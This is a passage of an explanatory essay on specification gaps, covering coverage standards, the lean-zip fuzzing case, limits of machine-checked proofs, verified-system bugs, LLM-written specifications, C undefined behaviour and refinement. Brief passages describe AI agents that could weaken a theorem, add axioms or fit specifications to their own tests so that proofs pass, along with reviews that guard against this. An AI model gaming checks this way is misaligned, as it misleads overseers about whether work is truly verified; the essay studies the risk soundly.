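Under the standard, engineers who want to raise coverage must write any extra tests from the requirements, not from the unexecuted code. Official guidance quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues explains that people who test from code naturally treat its actual output as the expected result. Such a test would turn an undecided behaviour into a rule, or a bug into an expected answer. Under the same guidance, code counts as "exercised" only if someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it. A test like the one in Commons Codec would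 not qualify, because it ran a method without checking the result.

Top-level requirements cannot settle choices that arise only during design. Under the standard, engineers record these choices as *derived requirements* and test them like any other requirements. If they leave one out, the code that implements it will probably have no test, and structural coverage analysis can reveal the omission.

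How much code the tests must exercise depends on how critical the software is. Levels A to C require tests that run every statement, and levels A and B also require every decision to come out both true and false. Suppose a sign-up form accepts anyone who is an adult or has a parent's consent. Testing an adult without consent and a child without consent produces both outcomes, but a program that ignored consent would pass both tests.

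Level A therefore requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that means adding a test for a child with consent. A decision with n inputs generally needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ.

This stricter measure can expose an error even when every test passes. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A and exactly one of B and C", but the programmer typed B in place of A:

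| Test | A | B | C | Required result | Result of "B and exactly one of B and C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | false | false | false |
| 3 | true | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | true | true | true | false | false |

The four tests would fully cover the correct code but not the faulty code, because no test shows the effect of "exactly one of B and C" when B is false. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to fill this gap might choose A true, B false and C true. The required result is true but the program returns false, which exposes the mistake.

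Coverage analysis reveals a missing requirement only when the unrequired behaviour has its own code that the tests do not reach. Program B reverses ties on the same line that sorts every list, so any test runs that line. Coverage is therefore complete and every written requirement has a test, even though the specification leaves the order of ties open.

### The lean-zip case

In April 2026, a blogger tried to break lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and the findings fell into different categories. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

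The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the experiment. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude received the code with its theorems and documentation removed, so that it would not know the code had been verified. The agent used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes and memory errors. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs.

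They found no memory fault in the Lean application code. Memory safety is decided, since no acceptable program may corrupt its memory, and the fuzzers had now checked it on a very large sample. They were not looking for wrong output, though, so the evidence that decompression restores the right data is still the theorem. (How much a theorem guarantees depends on what it says: this one would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data unchanged.)

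The fuzzers did crash the archive parser, which reads ZIP files. Each entry in a ZIP file has a header that gives the entry's compressed size. When the header in a 156-byte file gave a size of several exabytes, the parser requested that much memory and the program stopped. This is a denial-of-service fault, because an attacker could use such a file to shut down a service. The ordinary unzip program compares the stated size with the size of the file before requesting memory.

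The post first attributes the crash to the parser never having been verified, and later calls it "a missing specification". In the grid, these are different diagnoses. If a written requirement prohibited crashes on malformed archives, the behaviour was decided, but no test or proof checked it. If no requirement covered false sizes, someone first had to choose a rule, such as rejecting any entry that claims to be larger than the file containing it.

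The post supports the second diagnosis better, because the parser had no theorems and the post cites no other written rule for it. The two diagnoses are easy to confuse when the check is a proof. A proof needs a formal statement, so a module without theorems usually lacks both the statement and the check. A tester, by contrast, can run code that has no written specification.

The most serious finding was outside lean-zip, in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes became a request for 23. The program could then write far past the end of that space, which is called a buffer overflow. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

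A function that allocates memory must provide at least as much as the caller asks for. This behaviour was decided but unchecked. More theorems about lean-zip would not have exposed the error, because every Lean proof assumes that the runtime works. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the runtime belonged to W, the assumptions about the world, and one of those assumptions was false. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size could also trigger this fault. A size check in the parser would have stopped that file, but other Lean programs that pass an unchecked size to the runtime would still have needed the runtime to be fixed.

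## Does machine-checked proof close the gap?

Tests only sample a program's inputs, whereas a proof can cover them all. In a *machine-checked* proof, a program called a verifier confirms every step, so nobody has to trust the person or agent that wrote the proof.

The theorem has two parts. A *precondition* defines the inputs that the program must handle, and a *postcondition* defines what must be true when it finishes. For a program P, the proof establishes, for every input x:

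Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, P(x))

In the small version of the sorting example, a program proved correct must have one of the 4,096 input–output tables that meet the specification. The proof removes the sampling gap, but the program could have any of those tables, so Program B can be proved correct even though it puts Dev before Ana.

A precondition can cause a worse problem by excluding the inputs on which the program fails. Program A loses people who share an age, but anyone can prove it correct under the precondition that all ages differ. If no input satisfies the precondition, every postcondition is provable, and the proof is *vacuous*. Some proofs also don't establish that the program finishes. In those proofs, a program that runs forever meets any postcondition.

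A theorem may also cover fewer uses than the word "verified" suggests. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses proofs about fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed generated inputs to a library through a particular series of calls. Such a proof covers only that series of calls, and other programs may call the library differently.

An agent asked to prove a theorem could also make its job easier by changing the theorem. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a review that rejects a proof if the agent has changed a constant or reworded the conclusion, even when the verifier accepts the result. The review also rejects new axioms, which are statements that the verifier accepts without proof. A language model then looks for vacuous proofs, and a person re-examines any that it flags.

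### Testing a postcondition by proof

AutoCLRS is a library of classic algorithms that AI agents wrote and proved correct. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy (2026) recalls that it grew out of a conversation about whether AI could help build provably correct versions of the algorithms in a standard textbook. The open question was whether the theorems were strong enough to be useful.

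In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026), Swamy and Lahiri had agents write a small test for each algorithm and prove that it always passes. For insertion sort, the test sorts the list 3, 1, 2 and checks that the result is 1, 2, 3.

The proof of such a test can use only the algorithm's postcondition, not its code, so it succeeds only if every program that meets the specification would pass. If the test passes when run but the agent can't prove that it must, either the postcondition also allows a wrong result or a proof exists that the agent has not found.

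With the sign-up list, an agent could prove that Ana, Ben and Caro come out as Ben, Caro, Ana, because the two requirements allow no other order. It could not prove that Ana, Ben and Dev come out as Ben, Dev, Ana, even though program B always returns that order. The missing proof shows that the requirements don't specify the order of ties, but not whether they should.

In the first round, the agents found notable gaps in 8 algorithms and judged the other 44 specifications precise enough. One of the 8 was a shortest-path search whose postcondition did not require the paths to be shortest.

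Another was a hash table, which stores keys in a fixed number of slots. Inserting a key can fail if the table is full, so the insert function returns true or false. The postcondition specified precisely what must hold after "true" and required the table to be unchanged after "false". But it didn't restrict when the function could return "false", so a function that always returned "false" and never stored anything would have met the specification.

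The agent's test created a table with three slots, inserted one key and searched for it. The agent could prove that the search would succeed if the insertion did, but it could not rule out a failed insertion into an empty table, so the test needed a second branch for that case. Once the agents had strengthened the postcondition, they could drop the branch and prove that the insertion succeeds and the search finds the key.

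The most serious gap was in Prim's algorithm, which finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. The test used a triangle whose links have weights 1, 2 and 3, so the right answer is the two lighter links, with a total weight of 3. The agents could not prove that the algorithm returns them, because its postcondition covered only the sizes of the output arrays and a few values, such as the starting point being its own parent in the tree. It did not require the links to connect all the points, avoid loops or have a low total weight, so an output with no links at all would have been acceptable.

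A separate theorem was supposed to show that Prim's output is a minimum spanning tree, but its precondition was too strong for the theorem to be useful. After several rounds of work, the agents strengthened the specification and completed the proof. The code may have been right all along, since the gap was in what the proof guaranteed.

Swamy and Lahiri warn against concluding that the other 44 specifications are precise, because small tests do not exercise every part of a specification. The 8 gaps are therefore a minimum, and they come from a review of one library by people involved in the project. An agent that writes both the specification and the tests could also fit one to the other, for example by specifying how to sort only lists of three numbers. Swamy and Lahiri have not seen this happen, but they suggest having separate agents write the tests and hiding the tests from the agents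 that write the proofs. People still have to review the tests, although a list of three numbers is easier to judge than an abstract definition.

### Stating that nothing else changes

Suppose a function adds a person to a sign-up sheet, and its postcondition is that the person is on the sheet. A program could satisfy this postcondition by erasing the sheet and writing only the new name. A better postcondition requires the new sheet to be the old one plus the new person. The program could still erase the record of who has paid. A *frame condition* rules this out by stating what must stay the same.

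Frame conditions are tedious to write in full. If a system has 20 procedures and 50 variables, and each procedure changes two of the variables, the specification needs 20 × 48 = 960 statements that a variable does not change. The shorter condition "and nothing else changes" can be too strong. If the system also keeps a count of the people on the sheet, adding a person has to change the count.

In *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (1995), Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter proposed organising these statements by variable. For each variable, the writer states when it may change. The payment record, for instance, changes only when someone pays or gets a refund. The example then needs 50 statements instead of 960.

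Specification languages differ in how they treat a missing frame condition. In Pulse, the language of AutoCLRS, a function's precondition lists the memory it may use, and callers can rely on the rest staying the same. In TLA+, a language for modelling systems, a variable left out of a step's description may take any value afterwards, so writers have to list the variables that stay unchanged.

A specification also needs to require that something happen, which a frame condition does not do. The hash table that always reported failure satisfied its frame condition because it never changed anything.

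### What the model leaves out

Proofs about a system are proofs about a mathematical model of it. If the model omits a step, the system can still fail at that step even though the theorem is true.

A device joining a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 security standard exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell analysed this handshake in 2005. According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), they concluded that under various assumptions it produces a secret and strong key, even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the 2005 proofs as sketches, so they were not machine-checked. But a verifier would not have helped, because it can check only the model it is given.

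In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed how to break the encryption without learning the key. The attack, known as KRACK, works like this:

1. After the third message, the device installs the key and starts encrypting data. It numbers each packet from zero, and the encryption is safe only if it never uses the same number twice with the same key.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the access point assumes that the third message got lost and sends it again.
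3. The device installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering at zero. The attacker can then use the repeated numbers to decrypt traffic.

The key remained secret throughout, so the attack did not contradict anything He and colleagues had proved. Their model covered how the two sides agree on a key, but not when a device installs it.

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and argued for them informally. A year later, they found ways around both their own countermeasures and the slightly different one adopted for the standard. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that includes key installation and repeated messages. Without countermeasures, the model reproduces the attacks. They proved that, with certain later countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides.

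Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for faults in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data on several servers. In more than eight months of code review and testing, the team found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
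| Interface to the network, disk and memory | 11 | Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to ignore repeated requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported every program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood |

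One of the 11 was a crash in code generated from the proved part of Verdi. The code ran out of stack memory when it tried to update a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. As with the Lean runtime beneath lean-zip, the proof assumed that no memory errors would occur when the program ran.

IronFleet's server recognised repeated requests, although its specification did not require it to. A client that receives no answer sends its request again, so the server has to recognise repeats to avoid, say, adding to a counter twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation to take a counter to any value.

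IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not cover repeated requests, but they already knew this and did not consider it a bug. They had set out to prove a property called linearizability, which in their understanding does not include handling repeats. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still counted the omission as a bug, because applications generally expect such a server to carry out each request exactly once. The verifier could not settle this disagreement, because it was about what the specification should require.

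To find similar omissions, the team built a tool that disables random pieces of code and checks whether the proofs still pass. This is mutation testing applied to the specification instead of a test suite. On three IronFleet functions the researchers chose, the tool needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to disable the handling of repeats without failing verification.

### How proved code has held up

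Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. The totals are not directly comparable, since the unverified systems were larger and had far more users, but each had at least one protocol bug.

They attribute this to redundancy. A proved component can violate a property only if the code has an error and the specification or verifier has a matching one. That protection is weaker when the same agent writes the code and the specification.

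Cryptography provides a longer record. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, a library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified source. Twice they found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. Bhargavan helped build the library, so this is the developers' own account.

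Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also maintains a newer library, libcrux, whose record is disputed. Bhargavan writes that only part of libcrux is verified, that its documentation identifies that part, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports three errors in response. Two are in the formal specification of an encryption standard, where Symbolic Software says the code is right and the specification is wrong. In one of these, a rounding formula turns zero into 832 in one setting. The third is in a supporting theorem that treats 12-bit numbers as if they fitted in one bit.

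The two sides also disagree about whether anyone was checking the proofs. Bhargavan writes that all the code must pass verification before Cryspen accepts any change. Symbolic Software writes that the default settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, while Cryspen's documentation listed the modules as verified. Both sides agree that unverified code is a major source of faults. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's paper on the dispute, places nine of thirteen vulnerabilities in unverified code.

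Proof can also reduce what people have to read. Fonseca and colleagues note that a specification is often smaller and simpler than the program, and so easier to review by hand. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent proved a library correct while its contracts (the preconditions and postconditions) stayed fixed. The agent's proof took 27,993 lines, compared with 33,502 for the human version. A reviewer who trusts the verifier to check the proof can skip it and concentrate on the contracts. But even a short specification can have gaps, and Swamy and Lahiri warn that a careful reader can miss subtle ones.

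### Specifications written by language models

If agents also write the specifications, someone has to check whether they match the intent. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to turn 581 programming-contest problems into formal specifications. They made the specifications executable and tested each one with valid and invalid inputs and with right and wrong outputs. Some of the tests used inputs that contestants had designed to break other people's solutions.

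In one illustration, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that requires only that the number be at the returned position is too weak. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from zero, it accepts position 3, although the correct answer is 1.

The best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed all the tests on 77.8% of the problems. The other frontier models passed on 51.1% to 57.8%, and often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. The faulty specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

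The sampling gap applies to the tests of the specifications too. When Agarwal and colleagues used more tests, and more varied ones, the measured success rates fell steadily, so the true rates are probably lower than the reported ones. Contest problems also state their rules far more carefully than most software requests do.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) studied the reverse arrangement, in which people wrote the specifications and GPT-5 wrote the tests. The study used thousands of incorrect specifications, many written by students, for 43 requirements. They were written in Alloy, a language for describing how the parts of a system relate. One requirement was that only students can enrol in courses. The most common mistake was to write that no professor is enrolled, which excludes professors who are also students and allows people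 who are neither.

GPT-5 wrote the tests from the plain-language requirements. Each test was an example that the specification should either accept or reject. When the prompt included several sample tests, 247 of 258 tests (96%) were valid. The tests missed an average of 38.10% of the wrong specifications with one example of each kind per requirement, and 6.43% with five of each kind. These averages leave out any requirement for which GPT-5 wrote an invalid test, so they probably exclude some of the harder requirements.

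Most of the invalid tests came from a misread requirement, a problem that more tests would not fix. The requirement was that a professor cannot teach colleagues. The reference solution takes "colleagues" to mean professors who teach a course together, but many students took it to mean all other professors, and so did GPT-5. Over three runs, this misreading accounted for 9 of the 14 tests that contradicted the reference solutions. If GPT-5 had also written the specification, the tests and the specification might well have been consistent with each other and both wrong.

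Hillel Wayne, a consultant on formal methods, argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) that AI-written specifications often check nothing of value. His main example is a project whose specification allows a data import if the policy permits unsigned data or the data is signed. It then checks that the import fails when neither condition holds. This follows from the definition, so the check can catch only a mistake in writing the definition. The specification file did not compile, so nobody had run it.

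Wayne reports the same weakness in almost every AI-written specification, but examines only one project in detail. As a counterexample, Wayne cites an expert who used AI to write a much more demanding property, which requires that a read never return out-of-date data. The user's skill may therefore matter as much as the model's. Even so, Wayne and a client could not get Claude to write a good property about how a system changes or what it must eventually do. Wayne wrote this in March 2026 and said it might be obsolete by June.

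People make the same kind of mistake. Fonseca and colleagues found two specification bugs, one of them in a Chapar example where a user uploads a photo and then posts about it. Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The check was supposed to confirm that the photo was there, but it tested the post again, so it could never fail. The developers fixed it by replacing one variable name.

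## Why are some specifications left open on purpose?

Specification writers often leave a result open because fixing it would rule out useful implementations. POSIX, for example, does not fix the order of equal elements after a sort, so a library may use any sorting method, including one that reorders them but is faster or needs less memory.

Some specifications are also left open because machines differ. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) reports that shifting the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places gives 0 on ARM and PowerPC processors but 1 on x86. If the C standard required one of these answers, compilers for the other machines would usually have to add instructions to each shift. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) explains that C's designers wanted each basic operation to become a single instruction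 on the slow processors of the time.

Leaving a result unspecified also makes it easier to change the implementation later. For example, the order in which a program visits a hash table's entries depends on how the table turns keys into positions, and Java's documentation doesn't guarantee this order. A book chapter from Abseil, Google's open-source library project, gives two reasons to change how keys are turned into positions: researchers find faster methods, and attackers who can predict the positions can slow a service down.

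### Refinement

An implementation may make any choice that the specification allows. Computer scientists call this relation *refinement*. For each input x, let S(x) be the set of results that the specification allows and I(x) the set of results that the implementation can produce. The implementation refines the specification if, for every x, it produces some result and

I(x) ⊆ S(x)

For the list of Ana, Ben and Dev, S(x) contains two orders. Program B always returns one of them, so it refines the specification.

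Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, describes two features that make refinement useful to a team. A refinement of a refinement also refines the original, so developers can settle open choices in stages. And if someone replaces one component with a refinement of it, the new program refines the old one. A caller can therefore accept a new sorting library without rechecking its own code, as long as it relies only on the two sorting requirements and not on the order of ties.

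### The three categories in C

The C standard sorts open behaviour into three categories:

| Category | What the standard requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation-defined | Each implementation chooses a result and documents it | `sizeof(int)`, the number of bytes in an ordinary integer, is 4 on most current machines and 2 on some small ones |
| Unspecified | The result is one of several possibilities, and nobody has to document which | `f() + g()` may call either function first, so if both print a message, the messages may appear in either order |
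| Undefined | Nothing | `INT_MAX + 1` adds one to the largest value an ordinary integer can hold |

A compiler may choose which of `f` and `g` to call first, but it must call both. For undefined behaviour, S(x) contains everything the machine could do, including crashing or corrupting data, so any program refines it. Undefined behaviour therefore works like a precondition in a proof. The programmer must ensure that the case never arises, and the standard places no requirements on a run in which it does.

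### How a compiler removes a safety check

An optimising compiler is an early automated implementer. Its specification is the programmer's C code, read according to the standard, and its output is machine code that people seldom inspect. Consider this function, which changes the age on a sign-up record:

```
void set_age(struct person *p, int age) {
    int old = p->age;
    if (p == NULL)
        return;
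    p->age = age;
}
```

The variable `p` is a pointer, the memory address of a record. It may also be null, which means that there is no record, and the programmer has written a check for that case. But the compiler can remove the check:

1. The first line reads the age stored at `p`. Reading through a null pointer is undefined.
2. The compiler may therefore assume that `p` is not null.
3. On that assumption, the test `p == NULL` always fails, so the compiler deletes the check.
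4. Nothing uses `old`, so the compiler deletes the first line too.

The remaining function writes to `p` without checking anything. The LLVM Project Blog's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #2/3* (2011) uses a similar function to show that the order of the compiler's steps matters. If the compiler deletes the unused line first, it has no reason to assume that `p` is not null, so it keeps the check. Both results are valid, so a test with a null pointer might pass with one version of a compiler and fail with the next.

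Wang and colleagues describe a case from the Linux kernel, recorded in 2009 as a security vulnerability. A function read from a pointer before checking whether it was null. Reading from a null pointer would normally have stopped the process, but an attacker could get past the read by making memory at address zero accessible. The check should still have stopped the function, but the GCC compiler had deleted it, which gave the attacker a way to gain extra privileges.

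### How common such code is

Wang and colleagues call code *unstable* if a compiler may discard it only because of undefined behaviour. Their tool, Stack, looks for such code by optimising each function twice, first ignoring undefined behaviour and then assuming that it never happens. It reports whatever disappears only in the second pass. In `set_age`, the first line has undefined behaviour if `p` is null, but the function reaches the `return` only if `p` is null. No input reaches the `return` without undefined behaviour, so Stack would report the check.

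Between July 2012 and March 2013, developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs that Stack had found, 32 of them in the Linux kernel. The team also ran Stack on the 8,575 packages in a release of Debian Linux that contained C or C++ code, and it reported unstable code in 3,471 of them (40%). That is not the share of packages with a vulnerability, because some reports concern checks that were redundant anyway. For the Postgres database, where the researchers examined all 68 reports, they sorted them as follows:

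| Reports | Finding |
|---|---|
| 9 | The developers fixed the code after seeing that it could crash the server |
| 29 | At least one of two commercial compilers discarded the check |
| 26 | No compiler in the survey discarded the check yet |
| 4 | The code was redundant and harmless |

Code in the third row can fail later without anyone editing it, because the compiler can change. Wang and colleagues gave six unstable checks to several versions of GCC. The 2001 version discarded one, and the 2013 version discarded five. Turning optimisation off does not reliably prevent this, since some other compilers discarded checks even at their lowest optimisation setting.

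A passing test of undefined behaviour shows only what one compiler and one machine did. For example, dividing the most negative 64-bit integer by −1 gives a number too large to store, which is undefined in C. Postgres checked for this after doing the division. Its developers had tried the case in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK". Wang and colleagues believe that the developers tested on a 32-bit machine, where a library routine returned a wrapped-round number. On 64-bit x86 machines, the processor's division instruction halts the program instead, so anyone able to send a query could crash the server.

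### The compiler writers' defence

Chris Lattner, the architect of the Clang compiler, argues in *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (LLVM Project Blog, 2011) that each kind of undefined behaviour lets compilers produce faster code. One example is a loop that counts i from 0 to N inclusive. If overflow is undefined, the compiler can assume that the loop runs exactly N + 1 times. If overflow wraps round instead, the loop never ends when N is the largest integer, and having to allow for that case rules out important optimisations.

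Compilers also have a good reason to delete null checks. When they copy the body of one function into another, they often produce checks that repeat an earlier one. A compiler cannot easily distinguish these from a check that the programmer needed but put in the wrong place.

Some critics deny that the standard gives compilers this licence. Yodaiken (2018), in *undefined behavior and the purpose of c*, points out that the 1999 edition moved its sentence on the range of possible behaviours into a non-binding note. Yodaiken argues that compiler writers took this as permission to assume that overflow never happens, and to delete tests for it while generating code that overflows. Wang and colleagues accept that the deletions are legal but think compilers go too far. Many processors record whether an addition overflowed, and the standard also allows a compiler to turn the programmer's test into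 an efficient check of that record.

Claims about how much speed compilers gain by exploiting undefined behaviour long rested on opinion. In *Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C*, a message to a compiler mailing list, Lopes called some of the gains more than negligible, cited a loop that ran 39% faster, and suggested measuring each kind of undefined behaviour separately. Popescu and Lopes later did this by changing LLVM, the system behind Clang, so that they could switch off 18 ways of exploiting undefined behaviour, and running 129 performance tests on 24 programs. For the programs and categories they tested, the overall gains were minimal, and small improvements to the compiler could often recover the speed lost by switching them off.

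The two findings are compatible, because one fast loop may account for little of a program's running time. But the study measured only how giving up these optimisations affects speed. Detecting every invalid memory access while a program runs would slow it down more.

### Defining more behaviour

A project can also narrow the specification for itself. GCC's option `-fwrapv` makes overflowing integers wrap around, and `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` keeps checks like the one in `set_age`. Code that needs such an option is correct only when compiled with it. In 2013, Wang and colleagues found that GCC had no similar option for shifts or division, and that other compilers might not support the existing options or might interpret them differently.

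Other languages leave less open. Java sets new fields and array elements to a default value such as zero and checks every array access, which makes programs somewhat slower. C++ has started to leave less open too. In its 2026 edition, reading a local variable that has no value yet is still an error but no longer undefined behaviour, so a compiler can't assume that it never happens. The edition also defines a hardened standard library that checks many common operations for out-of-bounds access. Dargo (2026), in *C++26*, reports a slowdown of about 0.3% from such hardening in real deployments, where it has caught thousands of bugs.

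Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done (again)!*, reports that in June 2026 the C++ committee adopted a catalogue of every case of undefined behaviour for the next edition of the standard, C++29, and planned to review the cases one by one. The catalogue doesn't define the behaviour in any of these cases, but programmers and tool builders can use it to see what the standard leaves open.

### The refinement paradox

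A permitted choice can break a property that nobody wrote down. Suppose the sign-up system has to seat each member at one of ten tables, numbered 0 to 9, and the specification allows any table. The implementer uses the last digit of each member's secret four-digit PIN as the table number, to spread people evenly. Every member gets a valid table, so the program refines the specification. But the seating plan is public, so anyone who reads it learns the last digit of every member's PIN.

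Checking one result at a time can't expose the leak, because every table number is acceptable. A tester has to compare two runs that differ only in the PIN. If PIN 4821 leads to table 1 and PIN 4826 to table 6, the secret affects what outsiders see. The missing requirement is *noninterference*. For a deterministic program P with public input x, it requires that

P(x, h) = P(x, h′)

for all secrets h and h′. An ordinary postcondition covers a single run, so it can guarantee this only by fixing the table for each public input, which removes the freedom altogether.

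Morgan (2007) states the paradox in general form: "copy the secret" is a refinement of "choose any value". Refinement does not preserve the safety that the specification seems to have when the reader imagines a random choice. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, likewise says that refinement does not in general preserve noninterference.

Morgan's 2009 paper fixes the definition by tracking which values of the secret remain possible after an observer has watched a run. A secure refinement may leave the observer more uncertain than the specification does, but never less. The PIN-based program is not a secure refinement because it leaves 1,000 PINs possible, while an arbitrary choice of table leaves all 10,000 possible.

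The stricter rule must assume that an attacker sees every intermediate public value and the path the program takes. Under this assumption, a program that displays a PIN and then overwrites it with 0 has leaked the PIN, even though the final display is harmless. Without the assumption, developers could no longer refine one part of a program at a time and rely on the whole program staying secure.

### When users depend on behaviour nobody promised

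A specification can leave behaviour open so that implementers can change it later, but users can take that freedom away by relying on what the system currently does. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once a system has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its documentation promises. Engineers call this *Hyrum's law*.

The C function `memcpy` copies a block of memory from one place to another. Its manual tells programmers not to use it when the two places overlap, and to use `memmove` instead. For years, common versions of `memcpy` copied from the lowest address upwards, which happens to work when an overlapping block moves down. Suppose memory holds A B C D and a program copies B C D one place to the left:

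| Step | Copying upwards | Copying downwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1 | B B C D | A B D D |
| 2 | B C C D | A D D D |
| 3 | B C D D | D D D D |

The first three places should end up holding B C D. Copying downwards overwrites C before the program has copied it, then does the same to B.

In 2010, the GNU C library, glibc, gained a faster `memcpy` that copied from higher memory addresses to lower ones on some Intel processors. JCHuynh (2010), in *Strange sound on mp3 flash website*, reported that music in Adobe's Flash player sounded terrible on a test version of Fedora 14 but fine on Fedora 13. Other users swapped library versions until they found the release that introduced the fault. A memory-checking tool then showed Flash copying 1,280 bytes between addresses only 1,024 bytes apart.

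The library's maintainers had broken no promise, and one of them blamed software that violated well-known rules. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, asked what users had gained. In a rough comparison on blocks of the size Flash was copying, his own simple version, which copied upward, was at least as fast as the library's. On Sourceware's bug tracker, he also objected that the library chose a version of `memcpy` to suit each processor, so developers' tests might never run the code their users would run.

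Torvalds wanted `memcpy` to handle overlaps as `memmove` does. This would have been a legitimate refinement, because `memmove` does everything that `memcpy` promises. Ulrich Drepper, a glibc maintainer, replied that faulty programs should not constrain future implementations. The maintainers compromised by letting existing programs keep a version that tolerated overlap, while newly compiled ones got the new `memcpy`. That restored the sound in Flash, but recompiling an unchanged old program could bring the fault back.

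### Varying behaviour on purpose

Maintainers can prevent this kind of dependence by making the behaviour unreliable from the start. In *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, eaftan describes how Google did this with Java's hash tables. The order of their entries could stay the same for years and then change with a new version of Java, breaking code that relied on it. A typical example was a test that was too strict and expected the entries in one particular order, a problem that also occurs in coding benchmarks. Google's engineers changed their copy of Java so that the order varied between runs, and developers could fix the random seed when they needed to reproduce a failure. Go has varied the order of its hash tables, which it calls maps, since its first stable release in 2012.

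Varying the order makes a test that wrongly depends on it fail early, while its author still remembers writing it. But code can also come to depend on the variation. Abseil's chapter mentions code that uses the varying order as a crude source of random numbers and would break if the order became fixed. The alternative is to promise the behaviour, as JUnit, a testing tool for Java, did when a new Java version changed the order in which it ran tests. Eaftan recommends this where leaving the order open brings no benefit.

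GREASE, a technique published in 2020 as the internet standards document RFC 8701, applies deliberate variation to TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. A browser opens a TLS connection by listing the features it supports, and the server must ignore any it doesn't recognise so that browsers can add new ones later. This rule is clear, unlike the ambiguous passages in some protocol standards. But if no browser sends anything unfamiliar, a server that breaks the rule can go undetected for years, then refuse connections when a new feature arrives.

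With GREASE, browsers add meaningless values to their lists, chosen at random from a reserved set. A faulty server then fails as soon as such a browser connects, while its operator can still fix it easily. Go leaves the order of a map unspecified, but the TLS rule already specified what servers must do, so GREASE uses ordinary web traffic to check that they comply.

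## How do language models fill in what a request leaves out?

A language model fills gaps in a request with whatever its training makes likely, given the request and any existing code it can read. It has no developer-written rules for filling them, as a compiler does for gaps in its specification. Those rules let a patient reader find out why a compiler removed a null check.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated these influences. They asked four coding agents, built on Claude and GPT models, to add a function to a small web service that manages tasks and projects. The request left a choice open, such as whether to return a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1", and the hidden tests accepted both. The experiment covered six such choices.

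All four agents favoured the same option in each of the six choices when the service contained no similar code. When all the similar code used the opposite option, they chose that option in 359 of 360 runs. This partly reflects their instructions, which told them to follow existing conventions, but the agents still had to decide which conventions to follow. When the files about tasks disagreed with the files about projects, they followed the task files about 96% of the time.

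A written rule could override the existing code. Zhu and colleagues tested several kinds of guidance on two of the agents, with all the existing code conflicting with the option they wanted. With a rule that explicitly took priority over existing code, 59 of 60 runs produced working code with the wanted option. With only a code example of that option, 38 did, and with no guidance, none did.

Every option in this experiment was acceptable. Defaults cause trouble when the person making the request needs one particular result and hasn't said so.

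### How often models meet unstated requirements

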